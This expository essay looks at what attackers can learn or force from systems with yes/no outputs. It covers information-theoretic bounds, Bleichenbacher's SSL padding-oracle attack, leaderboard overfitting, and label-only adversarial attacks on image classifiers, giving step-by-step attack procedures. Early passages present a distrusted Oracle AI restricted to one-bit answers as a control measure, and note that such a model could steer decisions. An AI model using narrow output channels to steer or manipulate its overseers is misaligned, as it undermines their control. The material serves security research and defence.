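# What an attacker can still gain from a model with a one-bit output

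## What a one-bit output is and how much it can reveal

A one-bit output is an answer with only two possible values, such as yes or no. Many machine-learning systems answer their users this way. A spam filter delivers a message or holds it back, and a fraud check accepts a card payment or declines it. The answer usually comes from a much more detailed calculation that the operator keeps hidden. Researchers have also proposed the restriction as a safety measure, including in schemes where people question a distrusted AI, far more capable than they are, and let it answer only a single yes or no. In both settings, sending only one bit at a time should limit how quickly the recipient learns and how much harm the sender can do. A short calculation from information theory makes the limit on learning precise, but the limit on harm is less certain.

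### A filter and its parts

A spam filter that allows or blocks each message sent to a company's staff is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, called labels. This filter has two labels, "allowed" and "blocked". It first computes a score, such as a 0.93 probability that the message is spam, and then compares the score with a threshold chosen by the operator, such as 0.90. It blocks messages that score at or above the threshold and allows the rest. The sender sees only the label, so they can't tell whether a blocked message scored 0.91 or 0.999.

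All possible messages can be laid out in a space, with similar ones close together. The filter divides this space into an allowed region and a blocked region, and the surface between them is the decision boundary. Rewording a message deep inside the blocked region changes its score a little but not its label, while near the boundary, changing one word can flip the label. Adversarial examples exploit this. They are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that the model gives them the wrong label. Spam filters were an early target, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first demonstrations on simple spam filters to 2004.

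A query is one input sent to the model and the answer it returns, and a transcript is the full sequence of answers an attacker has received. Researchers sort attacks by what a query returns. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) distinguishes white-box access, where the attacker has the whole model, from score-based access and from decision-based access, where the attacker sees only the label. Attacks of the last type are called label-only or, in many papers, "hard-label" attacks. *GuidedRay* (2026), an attack on image classifiers, keeps to this strict definition. Each query returns only the top label, and the attacker sees no scores, parameters or training data. A narrow output doesn't limit what the attacker has beforehand, though, and the *GuidedRay* attacker starts with at least one example that the classifier already puts in the target category.

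Hiding the score makes the attacker's job much harder. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Low Query Budget* (2020) points out that a query that returns scores yields far more information than one that returns a label. A score from 0 to 1, printed to two decimal places, has 101 possible values, while the label has two. The score also changes with small edits, so a spammer who could see it would know whether swapping a word had helped. With only the label, the spammer might swap fifty words and see "blocked" every time, without learning whether any of the swaps helped.

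Much of the experimental evidence comes from image classifiers with ten or a thousand labels. A label out of a thousand can carry almost ten bits, but the attacks often discard most of that information. Chen and colleagues reduce every answer to 1 if the altered image now has a different label from the original and −1 if it does not. (When the attacker wants one particular wrong label, the value is 1 only for that label.) Their attack needs nothing else from the classifier. *PopSkipJump* (2021), a related attack on classifiers whose answers are partly random, treats the classifier from the start as returning either "class c" or "not class c". Attacks like these would run unchanged against a service with a one-bit output, so their results apply there too. Results for an attacker who trains a copy of the model on its full labels do not, because the copy learns from which of the thousand labels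 the model returns, and a two-label service would reveal less.

### Three adversaries and four gains

The obvious adversary is an outsider who sends queries. Vassilev and colleagues call this capability query access in the NIST taxonomy, and give the example of a cloud service customer who submits inputs and receives labels or confidences.

The party who trained the model is a different sort of adversary. If the company bought its filter from a vendor, the vendor controlled the training code and the weights and could have planted a backdoor, a hidden property that lets anyone who knows a secret change the filter's output. Vassilev and colleagues note that control over source code is a particular concern when a customer outsources training.

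Finally, the adversary may be the model itself. This possibility matters for an Oracle AI, a system that its designers allow to act only by answering questions, if they cannot be sure what it is trying to achieve. None of the six capabilities that NIST lists for attacks on predictive models fits this case, because all six belong to an attacker outside the model.

These adversaries can have four goals. The first is to force a wrong answer, as when a spammer gets an advertisement delivered. The second is to learn something hidden, such as a cryptographic key or whether a certain person's record was in the training data. The third is to copy the model's weights or just its behaviour. The fourth is to steer the decisions people base on an answer. NIST classifies forcing a wrong answer as an integrity violation, and both learning something hidden and copying the model as privacy compromises. Steering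 has no obvious place in this scheme, since the answer might even be correct.

One gain can also lead to another. An outsider who has copied the filter can search the copy for messages it wrongly allows, without querying the original filter, and then try those messages on the original. Attacks that work on one model often work on another trained for the same task.

### Counting transcripts

Stone (2018), in *Information Theory*, introduces the bit with a traveller who does not know the way. At each fork, someone tells the traveller "left" or "right". One instruction picks between two destinations, two pick among four, and three pick among eight, so n instructions pick among 2^n destinations.

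Each yes-or-no answer an attacker receives at most doubles the number of possible transcripts, so k answers can form at most 2^k. Ten answers allow at most 1,024 transcripts, and twenty allow about a million.

Choosing each query in light of the earlier answers lets an attacker make better use of the 2^k possible transcripts, but it doesn't create new ones. Suppose the attacker flips all the coins the attack will need before it begins. The first query is then fixed, the second depends only on the first answer, the third only on the first two answers, and so on, so the list of answers determines the entire exchange. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) uses this observation for an analyst who repeatedly queries the same dataset.

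To bound what the attacker can learn, suppose the attacker gets one try at guessing a secret. Let V be the chance that the best blind guess is right, which is the probability of the secret's most likely value. Smith calls this the vulnerability of the secret in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*. After k answers, the attacker has a transcript t and makes a guess, g(t).

- The attacker's total chance of success is the sum, over all transcripts t, of P(the transcript is t and the secret is g(t)).
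- Each term is at most P(the secret is g(t)), because two things are never likelier to happen together than one of them is alone.
- That probability is at most V, because no value of the secret is likelier than V.
- There are at most 2^k terms, so the chance of success is at most 2^k × V.

The argument holds for every outcome of the attacker's random choices, so it also holds on average. It doesn't depend on the attacker's skill or computing power, or on the secret's values being equally likely. *Fuzzy Extractors*, a paper on making cryptographic keys from fingerprints and other noisy data, gives the same fact in logarithmic form: an answer with at most 2^λ possible values lowers the secret's min-entropy, defined as −log₂ V, by at most λ bits on a suitable average.

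The bound also holds for attackers with more modest goals, such as learning half the digits of a key or guessing the secret within three tries. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) cites a theorem, known in the field as the "miracle" theorem, under which the same bound applies however one scores the attacker's success. The goal does change the attacker's chance of success before seeing any output. If the secret is a yes or no, such as whether a patient's record was in the training data, a blind guess is right half the time when both answers are equally likely, and a single output can reveal the answer.

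For a long secret, the bound keeps the attacker's chance of guessing it low until the number of answers approaches the secret's length in bits. A secret of 40 random bits has about 1.1 trillion possible values, so a blind guess has about a one in 1.1 trillion chance of being right. After 10 answers the chance is at most 1,024 times greater, or about one in 1.07 billion. The bound rises to one in 1,024 after 30 answers and one in two after 39. After 40 it is 1, so it no longer excludes anything. An operator who wants to keep the chance below one in a million has to stop at 20 answers, counting every account the attacker might control.

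The count is also correct only if each query has exactly two outcomes. If the filter sometimes times out, and the sender can tell, there are three outcomes per query and up to 3^k transcripts. A response time that varies with the secret adds further outcomes. Such an unintended signal is called a side channel, and restricting the official answer to one bit does not remove it.

### How much one answer carries

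Many answers carry less than the full bit we have counted for each so far. A binary digit can convey anything from zero to one bit on average, and Stone compares it to a pint bottle, which can hold anything from nothing to a pint. An outcome of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so rare outcomes carry more. Entropy is the average over the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, a head carries 0.15 bits and a tail 3.32, so the entropy is 0.469 bits.

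By the same formula, when a filter blocks 1% of messages, each "blocked" carries log₂(100), or about 6.64 bits, and each "allowed" carries about 0.0145 bits. The average is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits per answer. Someone watching the filter handle ordinary mail would therefore need about a dozen answers to collect one bit.

Entropy is an average, and Smith shows that averages of this sort can be a very poor measure of the risk that an attacker guesses a secret, so the figure above is not a twelvefold safety margin. For example, a login page that tests whether a guess equals a 40-bit password almost always answers "no", so the entropy of its answer is below a ten-billionth of a bit. Yet one test doubles the attacker's chance of guessing the password, from one in 1.1 trillion to two in 1.1 trillion, because the attacker can still guess a different password after a "no".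 Doubling is the most the bound permits for one answer.

Repeated password tests do not keep doubling the attacker's chance of success. Smith shows that when all values of a secret are equally likely and the answers contain no randomness, this chance equals the number of transcripts that can occur divided by the number of possible secrets. Password tests can give a yes on the first try, a yes on the second, and so on, or a no every time, so k tests have only k + 1 possible transcripts rather than 2^k.

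Another weakness of the 1% figure is that it describes ordinary mail, whereas an attacker writes the messages. The standard way to choose queries so that each answer reveals a full bit is binary search. Suppose the filter blocks an advertisement of 1,024 words and allows a newsletter of the same length. The spammer replaces the advertisement's words with the newsletter's, starting from the top, to find how many replacements change the label. Trying one replacement, then two, then three could take over a thousand queries, so the spammer starts with 512. If the filter still blocks the message, the change lies above 512, and the next query is 768; if not, the next is 256. Each answer halves the number of candidates, so ten answers leave one. If the label flips back and forth, the search still ends at one of the flips, because the two ends of the remaining stretch always have different labels.

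Each answer here carries a full bit if both halves are equally likely beforehand. A spammer who has reason to expect an early change would split the probability in half instead of the word count. Chen and colleagues use the same procedure on images, blending a picture with one the classifier already gets wrong until the mixture is at the decision boundary.

Against the 40-bit secret, the difference between halving and testing single guesses looks like this:

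| Answers received | Best chance when each question halves the possibilities | Best chance when each question tests one guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 1 in 1.1 trillion |
| 10 | 1 in 1.07 billion | 1 in 100 billion |
| 20 | 1 in 1.05 million | 1 in 52 billion |
| 30 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 35 billion |
| 40 | certain | 1 in 27 billion |

Both columns describe a one-bit output. Which one applies depends on the questions the system accepts, so a designer can't tell from the output size alone. Even in the left-hand column, the attacker may be unable to recover the secret, because the transcript can be enough to identify it in principle while the computation needed to find it takes impractically long.

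### What depends on the answer

The bound limits how much an attacker can learn about a secret, and therefore how much of a model they can copy, since its weights are also secret. It does not prevent a spammer from getting an advertisement delivered, which takes only a single "allowed". The spammer learns about the filter only to get that result. A vendor with a backdoor does not even need to learn about the filter, because the vendor knows the secret before the first query and uses the output only to get a message through.

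With steering, the gap between how much information an answer carries and how much can depend on it is even wider. A yes or no to "should we release this drug?" carries at most one bit, the same as a yes or no to "is it raining?", but that doesn't limit what depends on the answer.

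## A decryption server and a contest leaderboard that answer yes or no

Two older systems show how much the number of one-bit answers matters. A web server revealed only whether a decrypted message was correctly formatted, but about a million of these answers were enough to recover the message. The host of a machine-learning contest can answer yes or no about a hidden test set, and the published results stay close to the truth if there are far fewer answers than test items.

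### The formatting check in SSL

The SSL protocol protected web connections in the 1990s, and its later versions are called TLS. To open a connection, a browser could pick a random secret, encrypt it with the server's public key and send it. Both sides then computed the session's keys from this secret, so anyone who recovered it could read the whole session.

The browser encrypted the session secret with RSA, whose public key consists of a modulus n and an exponent e. The message is a number m below n, and the sender encrypts it as c = m^e mod n, the remainder after dividing m^e by n. Only the holder of a matching secret exponent can feasibly reverse this. Because the session secret is much shorter than n, the browser first padded it using the PKCS #1 standard. The padded message starts with the bytes 00 and 02, followed by at least eight random non-zero bytes, another 00 and finally the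 secret. After decrypting, the server checked this format. If it was wrong, the server sent an error and closed the connection. Otherwise, it carried on.

The error message was unintentionally a one-bit output. Bleichenbacher, in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* (1998), showed that an attacker who has recorded someone else's session can use the error message to decrypt the session's secret. The attack works even though the attacker can't complete a connection with the server, because the server sends the error before the step that requires knowing the secret.

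### Narrowing the range

If the attacker picks a number s and multiplies the recorded RSA ciphertext c by s^e, the result decrypts to s × m mod n, where m is the hidden message. The attacker can therefore have the server check any multiple of m. A "yes" means that the multiple mod n starts with the bytes 00 02, so it is at least 2B and less than 3B, where B = 2^(8(L−2)) for a modulus of L bytes.

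A small example shows how this reveals the hidden message m. Let the modulus be 100,000 (a real one is the product of two large primes), and let a number pass the check if it lies between 2,000 and 2,999. Suppose m is 2,345. The attacker knows only that m passes the check, so there are 1,000 candidates to start with.

1. The attacker tries multipliers from 34 upwards, since smaller ones (apart from 1) can't produce a number in the range. The server rejects them all until 129. Here 129 × 2,345 = 302,505, which leaves a remainder of 2,505.
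2. The attacker sees only the "yes", but knows that 129 × m lies between 258,000 and 386,871. The only part of that stretch with a remainder in the right range runs from 302,000 to 302,999. Dividing by 129 leaves the seven candidates from 2,342 to 2,348.
3. With so few candidates, the attacker can choose multipliers that are likely to pass. The server rejects 299, 300 and 342 and accepts 385, which leaves 2,343 to 2,345.
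4. The server rejects 812 and accepts 854, and only 2,345 remains.

This took 102 answers, of which three were "yes". Halving the candidates each time would have taken ten, but the server doesn't accept questions of that kind.

With a real key, a "yes" is much rarer. For a 1024-bit modulus, Bleichenbacher estimated that a random multiple passes about once in 364,000 tries and that the whole attack takes about 2^20 (one million) queries. Nearly all of those queries are needed to find the first few multiples that pass. The roughly one thousand halvings after that take only about 11,000. In his tests on 512-bit and 1024-bit keys, against a simulated server, the attack needed between 300,000 and 2 million queries. He also found that if the modulus is one bit longer than a whole number of bytes, random multiples pass far more often and about 8,000 queries are enough, though the server still returns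 only one bit per query.

The same procedure can forge the server's signature, because RSA signing and decryption both apply the secret exponent. The procedure never reveals the exponent.

The ciphertext and the public key already determine m, so in principle the attacker could compute it without the server. It stays secret only because nobody has a fast enough way to do this, and the server's answers make the computation easy. The 2^k bound still holds in a weaker form. An attacker without a server could guess all k answers and be right one time in 2^k, so the answers multiply the chance of success by at most 2^k for the same computing effort. After a million answers, that factor is so large that the bound doesn't rule out any attack.

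Later attacks needed far fewer queries. Kario (2023) reports in *Everlasting ROBOT* that a method Bardou and colleagues published in 2012 can decrypt a 1024-bit message with as few as 3,800 queries. A newer padding format, OAEP, resists Bleichenbacher's attack, but some implementations reveal whether the decrypted number starts with a zero byte. Manger's 2001 attack on these implementations needs as few as one answer per bit of the modulus.

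### Two decades of repairs

Servers differed in how much they revealed. Bleichenbacher describes how Hal Finney tested three SSL servers. One verified only the padding format, another verified more but sent different errors for different faults, and the third leaked nothing through its errors. The designers of TLS kept RSA encryption and told implementers how to hide the result of the padding check.

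In *The ROBOT Attack* (2017), Böck, Somorovsky and Young tested how well that had worked. They found vulnerable servers under 27 of the 100 most visited domains, including Facebook and PayPal, and flawed products from at least seven vendors, among them F5, Citrix and Cisco. As proof, they signed the sentence "We hacked Facebook with a Bleichenbacher Oracle" with Facebook's private key, without having the key.

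Böck and colleagues made small changes to Bleichenbacher's original attack, which had relied on error messages. They also looked for timeouts, dropped connections and duplicate errors, any of which could reveal whether a message was correctly formatted. Sending the server an incomplete sequence of messages exposed more vulnerable machines. They blame the TLS standard's countermeasures, which had grown so complicated that mistakes were to be expected, and recommend switching RSA encryption off. By Cloudflare's figures, only about 1% of its connections still used it.

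TLS 1.3, published in 2018, dropped this use of RSA, but older versions of TLS, encrypted email and other formats still allow the old padding. Kario showed in 2023 that several widely used libraries revealed the result of the check through response times alone. More cases followed in 2026. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2026-42768* describes one in the email decryption functions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The flaw is rated low severity because OpenSSL's developers know of no application that would expose it to a remote attacker. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-69247* (2026) describes a similar flaw in a popular Python library, which is rated high severity.

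OpenSSL uses a remedy called implicit rejection. When the padding is wrong, the decryption function returns a made-up key, computed from the ciphertext and the private key, instead of an error. Decryption then always appears to succeed, so the attacker gets no yes-or-no answer. The application must still avoid revealing the difference later. Mbed TLS's *Timing side-channel in RSA PKCS#1 v1.5 decryption (CVE-2026-50587)* (2026), an advisory from another encryption library, reports a fix for such a leak but still calls the operation dangerous. It lists error codes, logs and later protocol messages among the things that can reveal whether the padding was valid.

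### How entrants wear out a test set

In a typical machine-learning contest, entrants receive labelled examples for training and a test set whose labels the host keeps secret. They submit predicted labels for the test set, and the host publishes the share that are correct on a leaderboard. That share is meant to estimate the classifier's true accuracy, which is its accuracy on new examples from the same source. However, entrants can resubmit and keep the changes that raised their score, and some of those gains come from chance features of the test set. The classifier then overfits, which means its published accuracy is higher than its true accuracy.

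*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that lets someone raise their leaderboard score without being able to predict anything. For a test with two possible labels, the attacker submits many random lists of labels. Each list gets about half the labels right, some slightly more and others slightly less. The attacker discards every list that scored below half and takes a majority vote among the rest for each label. The remaining lists agree with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and voting combines these small advantages. After k submissions on n test items, the published accuracy exceeds 50% by an amount proportional to √(k/n).

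The attacker uses only one bit of each published score, whether it reached one half, so the attack would work equally well on a leaderboard that answered yes or no. With 10,000 test items and 1,000 submissions, a normal approximation gives the final list an accuracy of about 57% on the test items, but its accuracy on new examples is still 50%.

Analysts can also do this to themselves by accident. In an experiment in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training items and 10,000 test items, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. Their simulated analyst picked the attributes that correlated best with the label in the training data, but kept an attribute only if the correlation also appeared in the test data, a yes-or-no check. A classifier built from 500 of these attributes scored over 63% on the test set, although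 no classifier could be expected to do better than 50% on new data.

### A limit on the error

How far the measured accuracy on a leaderboard can drift depends on the number of possible transcripts. Dwork and colleagues take the chance of a misleading result for a classifier that someone fixed before seeing any answers, and multiply it by the number of transcripts.

- Suppose an entrant fixes a classifier before the host draws the n test items at random. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that its measured accuracy differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n).
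- Now suppose the entrant first receives k one-bit answers about the test set. With the entrant's random choices fixed, the answers can lead to at most 2^k final classifiers, one for each transcript.
- Someone who knew the entrant's method could list all these classifiers before the host drew the test items, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each. The chance that any of them is off by more than ε is at most 2^k × 2·exp(−2ε²n).
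- Setting this equal to δ, the risk the host accepts, and solving for ε gives an error of at most √((k ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)), with probability at least 1 − δ.

The table shows the result for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. For comparison, the middle column gives the limit when an entrant chooses k classifiers in advance and tests them all, so the limit has to cover only those k classifiers.

| k | Error limit, k classifiers chosen in advance | Error limit, final classifier chosen after k one-bit answers |
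|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 percentage points | 2.3 percentage points |
| 100 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 18.7 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 58.9 |

The last figure is useless, because a classifier that guesses between two labels is right half the time. A contest organizer with 10,000 test items can give 66 answers while keeping the error under 5 points. Giving 1,000 answers at the same error would take about 140,000 test items. These limits are somewhat pessimistic, because they cover the worst possible entrant. The voting attack gains about 7 points from 1,000 answers, where the limit is 18.7.

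A host can give more answers if either "yes" or "no" is rare, because fewer transcripts are then possible. Dwork and colleagues' SparseValidate procedure checks results against the test set and stops after a fixed number of failures. With 1,000 checks and at most 10 failures, there are about 2^78 possible transcripts instead of 2^1,000, and the error limit falls from 18.7 points to 5.4.

### The Ladder

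Blum and Hardt apply the same idea to a leaderboard. Their algorithm, the Ladder, compares each submission's accuracy with the best it has published for that entrant. If the new accuracy is higher by more than a set margin, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old figure, so most submissions reveal only that there was no clear improvement.

With a margin of 5 points, the published figure can rise only about 20 times, however often the entrant submits. A list of when those rises happened and what the new figures were is enough to reconstruct the whole transcript. For a margin η and t submissions, this list takes at most (1/η + 2)·log₂(4t/η) bits, and that number can replace k in the error limit above. The margin is then added to that limit, because the Ladder ignores smaller improvements. For 10,000 test items, a margin of 5 points and a 5%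 risk, the limit is 16 points after 1,000 submissions and 19 after a million. For a plain yes-or-no leaderboard, the limit is already 19 points after 1,000 submissions.

With the best choice of margin, the error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). This bound grows only logarithmically with the number of submissions, k, whereas under the voting attack the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with √k. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k / n), even for classifiers fixed in advance. The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best result so far, and an entrant whose submission doesn't beat that result by the margin never learns how good the submission was.

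Choosing a margin in advance is difficult, so Blum and Hardt tested a version of the Ladder that sets its own from the data. Under the voting attack on 4,000 test labels, its published figure stayed close to the true one, while the error of the standard leaderboard used by the contest company Kaggle grew quickly. They then reran a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The rankings barely changed, so honest entrants would have lost little. That contest had seen hardly any overfitting, though, so the rerun tests whether the Ladder harms honest entrants more than it tests how well the Ladder prevents overfitting.

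The guarantee also assumes that each entrant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items sufficient for a given error grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Ignoring logarithmic factors, an entrant with eight accounts doubles the error that the host has to allow for. Blum and Hardt suggest a more cautious design with one Ladder per rank instead of one per team, which doesn't need this assumption.

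### Answers compared with the size of the secret

Without a limit on submissions, a yes-or-no leaderboard would fail as completely as the SSL server did. Suppose the host reveals only whether a list has at least 5,000 of 10,000 labels right. An entrant submits a random list and its opposite. One passes and the other fails, unless both have exactly 5,000 right. Binary search between the two lists, as with the advertisement and the newsletter, takes at most 14 queries to find a passing list that fails when one particular label is changed. That list has exactly 5,000 correct labels. Changing any single label in it produces a "no" if that label was right and a "yes" if it was wrong, so 10,000 more queries reveal every label in the test set.

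With only 100 such queries, the entrant would learn 100 labels and gain about half a percentage point. The voting attack gains about two points from 100 answers because it collects a little information about every label at once. Both gains are small because 100 answers are few compared with the 10,000 hidden labels, and the leaderboard score is an average over all of them. Bleichenbacher's attacker used every query to find one number of about 1,000 bits, and the server answered about a thousand queries per bit.

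A contest host can limit each entrant to 100 questions, but a public web server has to accept connections from strangers and can't easily tell which of them are working together. The lasting fixes to TLS therefore removed the informative answer instead of limiting how often an attacker could get it.

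## An image classifier that returns only a label

The designers of TLS could remove the informative answer because no honest user needed it, but users of an image classifier need the label. The operator can still withhold the scores used to choose the label. This slows down an attacker trying to make the classifier mislabel a picture, but much less than one might expect.

### Why the wrong answers remain

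*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes an adversarial example in which a network correctly labels a photograph "tiger cat", then labels it "bus" after a small change to the pixel values. People often can't see the change.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, three per pixel, so a photograph of that size is a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. If the decision boundary passes close to this point in some direction, the images just across the boundary are adversarial examples. Hiding the scores doesn't move the boundary, so the same images still get the wrong label.

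Researchers measure the size of a change in two ways. The first is the straight-line distance between the two images. A distance of 10, spread evenly over the image, changes each number by about 6.6 of the 255 brightness steps in a standard image file. The second is the largest change to any single number. A common limit is 0.05, or about 13 steps.

Brendel and colleagues tested their attack on defensive distillation, a defence that makes the boundary between labels harder to find without moving it. An attacker who has the whole model can normally compute the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image raises the score for a wrong label fastest. Defensive distillation pushes the scores so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient almost vanishes, which had cut the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. Using only labels, Brendel and colleagues still found adversarial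 examples for the defended models. The changes were about as small as for an undefended model on handwritten digits, and about one and a half times as large on small photographs.

### A walk along the boundary

The method they used, the Boundary Attack, starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it towards the original.

1. The attacker picks a starting image, such as random noise, that doesn't get the original's label.
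2. The attacker adds a small random change that keeps the image equally far from the original, and queries the classifier.
3. If the label is still wrong, the attacker moves the image slightly towards the original and queries again. If the label is still wrong after that, the attacker keeps the new image. Otherwise, the attacker goes back to the previous one.
4. The attacker repeats this, adjusting the step sizes. About half of the sideways steps should keep the wrong label, which is the rate one would expect if the boundary is nearly flat at that scale.

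In one example, the walk starts from a photograph of a dalmatian and moves toward one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people see only a cat, but the classifier still returns "dalmatian".

On ResNet-50, a widely used classifier with a thousand labels, the Boundary Attack took an average of 1.2 million queries per image to stop improving. DeepFool, which reads gradients from the model, needed 7 ordinary evaluations and 37 gradient computations for changes of similar size. But the Boundary Attack's changes become too small to notice long before it stops improving. The attack also worked on two commercial models from Clarifai that recognize brands and celebrities, although most of the changes had to be larger and some left slightly visible noise.

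Query counts matter because services limit them. Chen and colleagues noted in 2019 that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, 1.2 million queries take 11 hours and 1,000 queries take about half a minute.

### Estimating a direction from labels

When a random step in the Boundary Attack fails, the attacker discards it. But a failed step suggests that the opposite direction leads deeper into the region with the wrong label. Chen and colleagues' HopSkipJump uses the results of both successful and failed steps. Each round has three stages.

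1. **Find the boundary.** Binary search between the current image and the original gives a point that is almost on the boundary, just on the wrong-label side.
2. **Estimate the direction across it.** The attacker sends B copies of this image, each with a different short random change u, called a probe. If a copy gets the wrong label, the attacker counts its probe as +u, and otherwise as −u. The average of these signed probes estimates the gradient, which at the boundary points straight across it.
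3. **Step and return.** The attacker moves the image in the estimated direction, halving the step if the label turns correct, and then starts the next round with a binary search back towards the original.

Suppose an image consists of only two numbers, and the original is the point (5, 5). The classifier returns the wrong label wherever 0.6x + 0.8y is more than 10, but the attacker doesn't know this rule. The shortest path from the original to the boundary runs in the direction (0.6, 0.8) and meets the boundary at (6.8, 7.4), a distance of 3.

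The attacker starts from (15, 5), which has the wrong label. Binary search along the line to the original ends near (10, 5), at a distance of 5. The attacker then sends four probes, each one unit long:

| Probe u | Label | Signed probe |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | wrong | (1, 0) |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | wrong | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| (0, −1) | correct | (0, 1) |
| (−0.8, −0.6) | correct | (0.8, 0.6) |

The signed probes average (0.3, 0.6), about 10 degrees off the true direction. HopSkipJump's first step is as long as the current distance to the original, so the attacker moves 5 units in the averaged direction, to about (12.2, 9.5). The next binary search ends near (7.7, 6.7). This round has reduced the distance from 5 to 3.2, and the smallest possible is 3.

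The attacker has to start the probes at the boundary, where about half of them cross it and each answer gives nearly a full bit of information. Farther away, so few would cross that the answers would be as useless as those from the spammer's fifty word swaps.

### The cost of many dimensions

Four probes are plenty in two dimensions, but a photograph has 150,528 dimensions. The quality of the estimate depends on the cosine of the angle between it and the true direction, which is 1 if the two agree exactly and 0 if they are at right angles. For B probes in d dimensions, with B much smaller than d, the expected cosine can be derived in four steps.

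- Take probes of length 1. The cosine between one random probe and the true direction is close to normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d.
- Giving the probe the right sign makes this cosine positive. The average absolute value of a normal variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so each signed probe contributes √(2/(πd)) on average.
- The sum of B signed probes therefore extends B√(2/(πd)) along the true direction. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles to each other, so the total length of the sum is about √B.
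- Dividing the first quantity by the second gives a cosine of about √(2B/(πd)).

For 100 probes on a 224-by-224 colour image, the cosine is 0.02, so the estimate is almost 89 degrees off. The cosine grows only with the square root of the number of probes, and it takes about 9,500 probes to reach 0.2. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves an exact formula for probes at right angles to each other, which gives the same value when d is large.

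Scores would improve the estimate only a little. They show how much each probe changes the score, not only whether it rises or falls, and the best estimate from B such measurements has a typical cosine of √(B/d). With 100 probes, that is 0.026, compared with 0.021 from labels. An attacker with only labels can make up the difference by sending 57% more probes. The larger advantage of scores is that they are informative everywhere, so the attacker doesn't need to find the boundary first or keep returning to it.

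An estimate of the best direction that is 89 degrees off can still be useful, because the nearest adversarial example is so close to the original image. Suppose the boundary is flat and 0.5 away from the original in the best direction, while the attacker's current image is on the boundary but 30 away from the original. A step of length 30 with a cosine of 0.02 moves the image only 0.6 in the best direction, but that more than doubles its distance from the original in that direction, from 0.5 to 1.1. A binary search back toward the original then reaches the boundary at a distance of about 19.

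HopSkipJump uses 100 probes in the first round, and the number grows in proportion to the square root of the round number. Each binary search takes about 26 queries for an image of this size, so 1,000 queries are enough for about five rounds. In the flat example, these rounds reduce the distance from 30 to about 8. Chen and colleagues measured a median of 9.75 on real photographs after 1,000 queries. The close match is partly luck, since the starting values are invented, but it shows that such weak estimates are good enough.

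### Cheaper searches

An attacker can save queries by searching fewer dimensions. For example, each probe could be drawn as a coarse 28-by-28 pattern and enlarged to the full image, which leaves 2,352 dimensions instead of 150,528. By the formula above, the cosine within this smaller space is eight times as high. The attacker gains only if coarse patterns contain more than one eighth of the true direction's length, the share that a random choice of 2,352 dimensions would give. *QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to HopSkipJump, using smooth, low-frequency patterns among others.

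Another is to get a hint from a substitute, a model for the same task that the attacker controls and whose gradient the attacker can compute. Even a substitute gradient whose cosine with the true direction is just 0.1 is as useful as about 2,400 random probes. Ma and colleagues use a few extra queries to measure how good each hint is and weight it accordingly. When they attacked the classifier ResNet-101 with 2,000 queries per image, using one substitute cut the mean distance from 21.2 to 7.1.

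A substitute may not help if its design differs from the target's. Ma and colleagues also attacked a vision transformer, which processes images differently from the ResNet models. After 10,000 queries, the mean distance was 4.6 without a substitute and 5.2 with ResNet-50 as the substitute. Adding a second substitute closer in design to the target reduced it to 3.6.

Attackers can also reuse what they learned in earlier rounds. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds momentum, a running record of past estimates that helps choose the next direction. This speeds up the search even if the individual estimates don't get better.

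If the limit applies to the largest change in any single number, the attacker doesn't need gradients. The RayS attack changes every number by the same amount, either up or down, so the attacker only needs to find a good pattern of increases and decreases. It starts by increasing every number, then tries reversing the direction of change in large blocks of the image, then in smaller ones. It keeps a reversal if a smaller change can now fool the classifier. Finding the size of that change takes a binary search of about ten queries.

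Wang, Zuo and colleagues found in *ADBA* that an attacker only needs to know which of two patterns can fool the classifier at a lower strength, not the exact strength each one needs. The attacker tries both at the same strength, and if only one fools the classifier, that one is better. Otherwise, the attacker tries again at a different strength. If each pattern has an even chance of working at the strength chosen, exactly one of them works half the time, so a comparison takes two attempts of two queries each on average, or four queries. In the paper's tests, the average was between 3.4 and 3.9.

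### From a million queries to a few dozen

Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with the Boundary Attack on 100 ImageNet photographs, using ResNet-50. The table gives the median distance between the adversarial example and the original. The last two columns show results for attacks that aimed for one particular wrong label instead of any wrong label.

| Queries | Boundary Attack, any wrong label | HopSkipJump, any wrong label | Boundary Attack, chosen label | HopSkipJump, chosen label |
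|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.9 | 9.8 | 87.5 | 72.0 |
| 5,000 | 32.0 | 2.3 | 82.9 | 38.8 |
| 20,000 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 40.9 | 11.0 |

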